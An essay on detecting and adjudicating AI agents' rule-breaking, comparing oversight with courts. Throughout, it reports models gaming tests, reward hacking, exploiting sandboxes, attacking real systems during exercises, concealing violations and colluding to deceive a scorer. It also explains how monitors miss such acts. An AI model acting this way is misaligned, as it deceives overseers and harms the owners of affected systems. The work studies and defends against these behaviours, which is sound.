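A small experiment suggests that the wording of a task can matter a lot. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess against a strong program, after telling it that the test would measure "your ability" to play. The model had access to a chess engine, and the prompt didn't forbid using it. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final message. Hoang then changed how the prompt described the ability under test.

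| What the prompt said | Games in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your ability", with a paragraph defining it as the model's own knowledge and reasoning | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| "your ability", with a linked definition reading only "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

None of these versions prohibited using the engine. Hoang concludes that overseers should distinguish between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking a stated one. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, just as an accountant's ability includes using a calculator.

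In a reply, Brendan Long objected that this is little comfort, because people who rely on an AI system need to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. Hoang found the short wording by trying 41 versions, which a user with one task and one attempt can't do. Most people would also understand that a test of chess ability excludes having a program choose the moves. Hoang is right that the first result doesn't establish knowing disobedience, but Long is also right that a model with this habit is unsafe to leave alone with vague instructions. A better-written norm fixes a misreading, but it doesn't stop a model that understands the norm from breaking it.

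### What does a restriction forbid?

Models can also stay within a restriction as it was built while going beyond what its designer intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for problems with the sandbox, a test environment isolated from other systems. The company found that models had exploited various mistakes in the sandbox's configuration but had not compromised any outside system.

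A workaround can comply with a restriction at one level of abstraction and break it at another. Suppose a company blocks an agent from a public library of software packages, and the agent copies a package from a colleague's machine instead. It has obeyed the rule "don't connect to that site". If the company wanted to keep out unvetted code, the agent has done what the block was meant to prevent. If the company only wanted to save bandwidth, the agent has done nothing wrong.

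Even an assessment of how serious an incident was depends on how the incident is described. In September, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models had been trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. That description is accurate and reassuring about the models' aims, but for the systems' owners it is more relevant that a model attacked their systems.

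Other models have broken rules they had evidently understood. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, counting it as cheating when a model left the scope of the exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions.

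AI agents are especially likely to cheat when a task is impossible. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four older models on 24 variations of a simple sorting task. When no honest solution existed, the agents often hacked the tests, sometimes despite an explicit ban, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft has tried to settle this kind of case in advance with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which tells a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules and ranks human control above finishing the job. The 37-page draft came out on 14 September 2026 and is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft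 also bans certain actions outright and that Microsoft has asked for comments on it.

The instruction forbids an agent that recognizes a restriction from weighing it against the value of the task, so the exceptions Claude Mythos Preview made would be violations. It also gives a detector something fairly concrete to check, because a run that hits a restriction should end in a reported failure.

Microsoft's guidance doesn't settle what a restriction covers. An agent that is blocked from a package library still has to decide whether using a colleague's copy counts as working around the rules or as an ordinary second choice. Microsoft could add that an agent should stop whenever it's in doubt, which would amount to always choosing the broad reading of the restriction.

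Suppose an agent that stops at every obstacle meets 100 in a week, of which 90 are faults such as dead links and 10 are real restrictions. It never evades a restriction, but it also abandons 90 tasks that it could properly have finished. People would soon tell it to be more persistent, and persistence is what leads agents to work around restrictions. When the agent can easily ask a person, asking is clearly better than abandoning the task or trying to get past the obstacle.

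### Detectors that read a written policy

When a detector has learned its norm from labels, changing the norm's level of abstraction means relabelling cases and retraining the detector. If the detector instead takes the norm as text, an operator who finds it too narrow can edit the wording without doing either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, released in October 2025 with downloadable weights, which reason from whatever policy the operator supplies and label content under it.

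OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool by rewarding consistent judgments on labelling tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The tool lets OpenAI launch a product with a strict policy and loosen it as the company learns how people use the product. Courts adjust their tests in a similar way, but the Ninth Circuit took 13 years to correct its description of the extrinsic test.

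*OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard* (joshuaberkowitz.us) reports that the released models did better than the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests, where a detector applies several policies. On a 2022 moderation dataset they were only slightly ahead of their competitors, and on another public test, ToxicChat, OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner did best. These tests measure whether a detector agrees with labels that people have already assigned, so they give little evidence of which level of abstraction it would choose when a policy's wording allows two.

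OpenAI acknowledges two main limits of having a model read a policy for every case. A conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and reading the policy takes more time and computing power. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore recommends the approach for nuanced subjects where developers have few labelled examples and can wait for a well-explained answer. Most norms that depend on the level of abstraction fit that description.

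Overseers in 2026 also use language models to read an agent's entire run instead of a single text. UK AISI's monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, labels individual actions, and gives a verdict on the whole run. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many violations it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss violations, the institute treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

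### Fixed rules for clear cases

A simple program can catch some violations, because detecting them requires no judgment about the right level of abstraction. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks in which agents can easily cheat, for instance by editing the files that test their work. One of its three detection methods just checks whether the agent changed those files. The others are an LLM judge and hidden tests. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

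An LLM judge can also handle the clear cases, but a fixed rule costs less to run and gives the same answer every time. However, a rule that only checks whether the test files were changed won't detect an agent that leaves them alone and writes a program that returns the expected answers.

A fixed rule is most useful where delay would cause harm. Anthropic now runs a learned classifier to detect attempts to aggressively probe a test environment, escape from it, or use internet access the model shouldn't have. Each flag triggers a fixed response, which blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Germany's 15-second limit is similar, since it determines only what happens to an upload until someone reviews the complaint.

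### A staged test with recorded reasons

*Altai*'s three steps can be adapted to an agent's conduct. In the build-cache example, a judge would first describe what the agent did at several levels: the commands it ran, their effects on the shared cache, and the purpose they served. It would then set aside whatever the instruction authorized or any competent worker would have had to do, such as listing the files and deleting the unused ones. Finally, it would compare only what was left, the deletion of a file still in use and the missing report, with the norm.

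A user who thinks the verdict is wrong can point to the step that caused the error, perhaps because nothing in the cache marked the file as in use. The first step is still the weak one, because if the judge describes the action only as "deleted old files to free up space", the later steps can't identify what was wrong with it.

A model's recorded reasons are also less trustworthy than a court's. OpenAI observed hallucinated chains of thought in its policy-reading detectors and lists them as a safety problem. In *PotARCin*, models often wrote down the correct rule and then failed to follow it. An overseer can test for this by giving a second judge only the recorded description and checking whether it reaches the same verdict. If it doesn't, something other than the stated reasons probably decided the case.

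### A stock of precedents

An LLM judge can use decided cases to resolve what a policy's wording leaves open. A few rated examples improved CopyJudge's scores more than its abstraction and filtration steps did. The most informative precedents are near-violations that were ruled acceptable, because they rule out broader readings of the policy. For "respect this restriction", a useful precedent might be a case where an agent found a site down, fetched the same public document from an official copy, and was ruled to have done nothing wrong.

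Publishing precedents for AI agents to follow, as courts do for people, could backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat marked "rejected".

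The habit also carried over to new problems. On a new task with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In a network of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

These agents saw working cheats in the middle of a task, so the results don't show that a well-explained list of past violations would have the same effect. They are still a good reason to give the judge all the precedents and show the agents only the norm, perhaps with examples of acceptable work. Secrecy is a fragile defense, as Hardt and colleagues warned about published classifiers, but letting agents read a list of successful exploits is unusually risky.

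### Appeal

Appeals help only when the detector wrongly flags something. A user whose agent stopped halfway through a job has a reason to complain, and a person can then review the case. Nobody complains about a violation that the detector missed, so appeals don't reveal those mistakes. Content ID's dispute figures and the Ninth Circuit's jury verdicts have the same gap.

Reviewing every flag does not uncover the violations that a classifier missed. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript tool reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Overseers therefore also need to review a random sample of the runs that passed. If reviewers read 1,000 of these runs and find violations in 10, they can estimate that about 1 percent of all passed runs contain violations, including ones nobody complained about.

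A reviewer should probably read what an agent did before reading its explanation, because agents are good at producing justifications. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that in 72 percent of cheating episodes the model had given an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### Sending close cases to people

Deferral means the detector decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to people. Suppose a detector rules on 1,000 cases, of which 800 are clear and 200 are close.

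| Cases | Number | Errors if the detector decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 24 (3%) | 24 (3%) |
| Close | 200 | 70 (35%) | 40 (20%) |

The detector makes 94 errors if it decides every case. If it sends the 200 close cases to reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time, the total falls to 64, with 24 errors from the detector and 40 from the reviewers. That is about a third fewer errors, with people deciding one case in five. Deferral helps as long as the reviewers are right on more than 65 percent of the close cases, which is the detector's accuracy on them.

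The calculation assumes that the detector can identify close cases. Handing over a close case prevents 0.15 errors on average (0.35 − 0.20), while handing over a clear one prevents none in this example.

| How the detector picks 200 cases for review | Close cases among them | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 88 |
| With some skill | 120 | 76 |
| Perfectly | 200 | 64 |

The usual way to choose cases for human review is to send those whose scores fall near the detector's threshold. This works badly when the detector uses the wrong level of abstraction, because it will then make errors with high confidence. A detector that compares plot outlines gives the pharmacist film a score well above the threshold, so the film is not sent for review.

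Disagreement between levels of abstraction would be a better signal for when to defer to a person. An overseer could run one detector on scenes and another on outlines, or give the same LLM judge a narrow and a broad wording of the norm, and defer whenever the verdicts differ. The cheese-shop version of "Forty Grams" would fail both tests and an unrelated story would pass both. The pharmacist film would pass one and fail the other, so it would go to a person. This method finds only cases that are borderline because of the level, so cases where the facts are unclear need a different signal.

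The 80 percent figure is also uncertain, for the same reasons as any estimate for jurors. If reviewers always see the detector's verdict first, some will defer to it, and their real accuracy on close cases will fall toward 65 percent. Showing reviewers the case before the verdict would help.

### What overseers can do that judges can't

An overseer can change both the norm and the cases it applies to, whereas a judge has to take the statute as Congress wrote it and the dispute as it happened. Rewriting the norm may reduce errors more than deferral does. Suppose a clearer policy turns 100 of the 200 close cases into clear ones, with the detector's error rates unchanged. The detector would then make 27 errors on 900 clear cases and 35 on 100 close ones, for a total of 62. That is slightly fewer than with deferral, and it requires no reviewers. Sending the remaining 100 close cases to people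 would reduce the total to 47.

Hoang's experiment is a small example of this, since a few words cut engine use from every game to one in ten. But each clarification sets a level of abstraction that may not suit the next case. If "your own reasoning" excludes a chess engine, it may also discourage the model from using a calculator in a physics test where nobody would mind.

Unlike courts, which have to wait for disputes and then argue about who was right, overseers can also make their own test cases with labels they can trust. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and LLM judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Its benchmark instead plants an exploit in each task that leaves a detectable trace when used, so a program can tell whether the agent used it. This solves the labelling problem only for planted exploits. An agent may still find a different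 exploit, and the overseer would then have to judge whether it cheated.

Unlike a copyright court, which can't make a novel harder to copy, an overseer of AI systems can sometimes remove the opportunity to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

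Finally, overseers can inspect the system and rerun its decisions with one fact changed. A court can't rerun Von Drachenberg's decisions from 2017 that way. Anthropic reran a transcript of one of its cybersecurity incidents after adding stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. So the attack didn't depend entirely on mistaking a real system for a simulated one, and the original transcript alone couldn't have established that.

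Inspection can miss violations. 茄子 reports that when UK AISI asked models whether they had broken the rules, the models didn't always admit it, and reading their reasoning didn't reveal every case either.

### Where oversight is harder than judging

Courts take months or years to decide a single dispute, and *Sedlik* is still undecided nine years after the tattoo. An agent can delete a file in less than a second. If a close case has to wait for a person, the overseer must choose what happens in the meantime. Pausing the agent often does little harm, much less than taking down a film review in the week of the premiere. It makes sense to pause before irreversible actions, and to let reversible ones go ahead and review them later.

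There are also far more cases to review. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and a fifth of them are close cases. If each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours a day, or nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. So the company can send people only a small fraction of the close cases, and should choose those with the most at stake. Because real violations are rare, most of what the reviewers read will be innocent, as with the flags on a large upload platform.

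The last difference, and the hardest to plan for, is that a copyright defendant has rarely practiced against the judge who will hear the case, while a model may have been trained on huge numbers of tasks scored by graders much like the detector that now monitors it. Some models may even have learned to seek a grader's approval for its own sake. Agents can also work together to deceive a grader. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

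An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for measurement. If a model's violations fall by 90 percent according to the detector used in training but by only 20 percent according to a held-out one, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from gaming the first detector. The held-out detector has to work at a different level of abstraction, or a model that has learned to evade the first will also evade the second.
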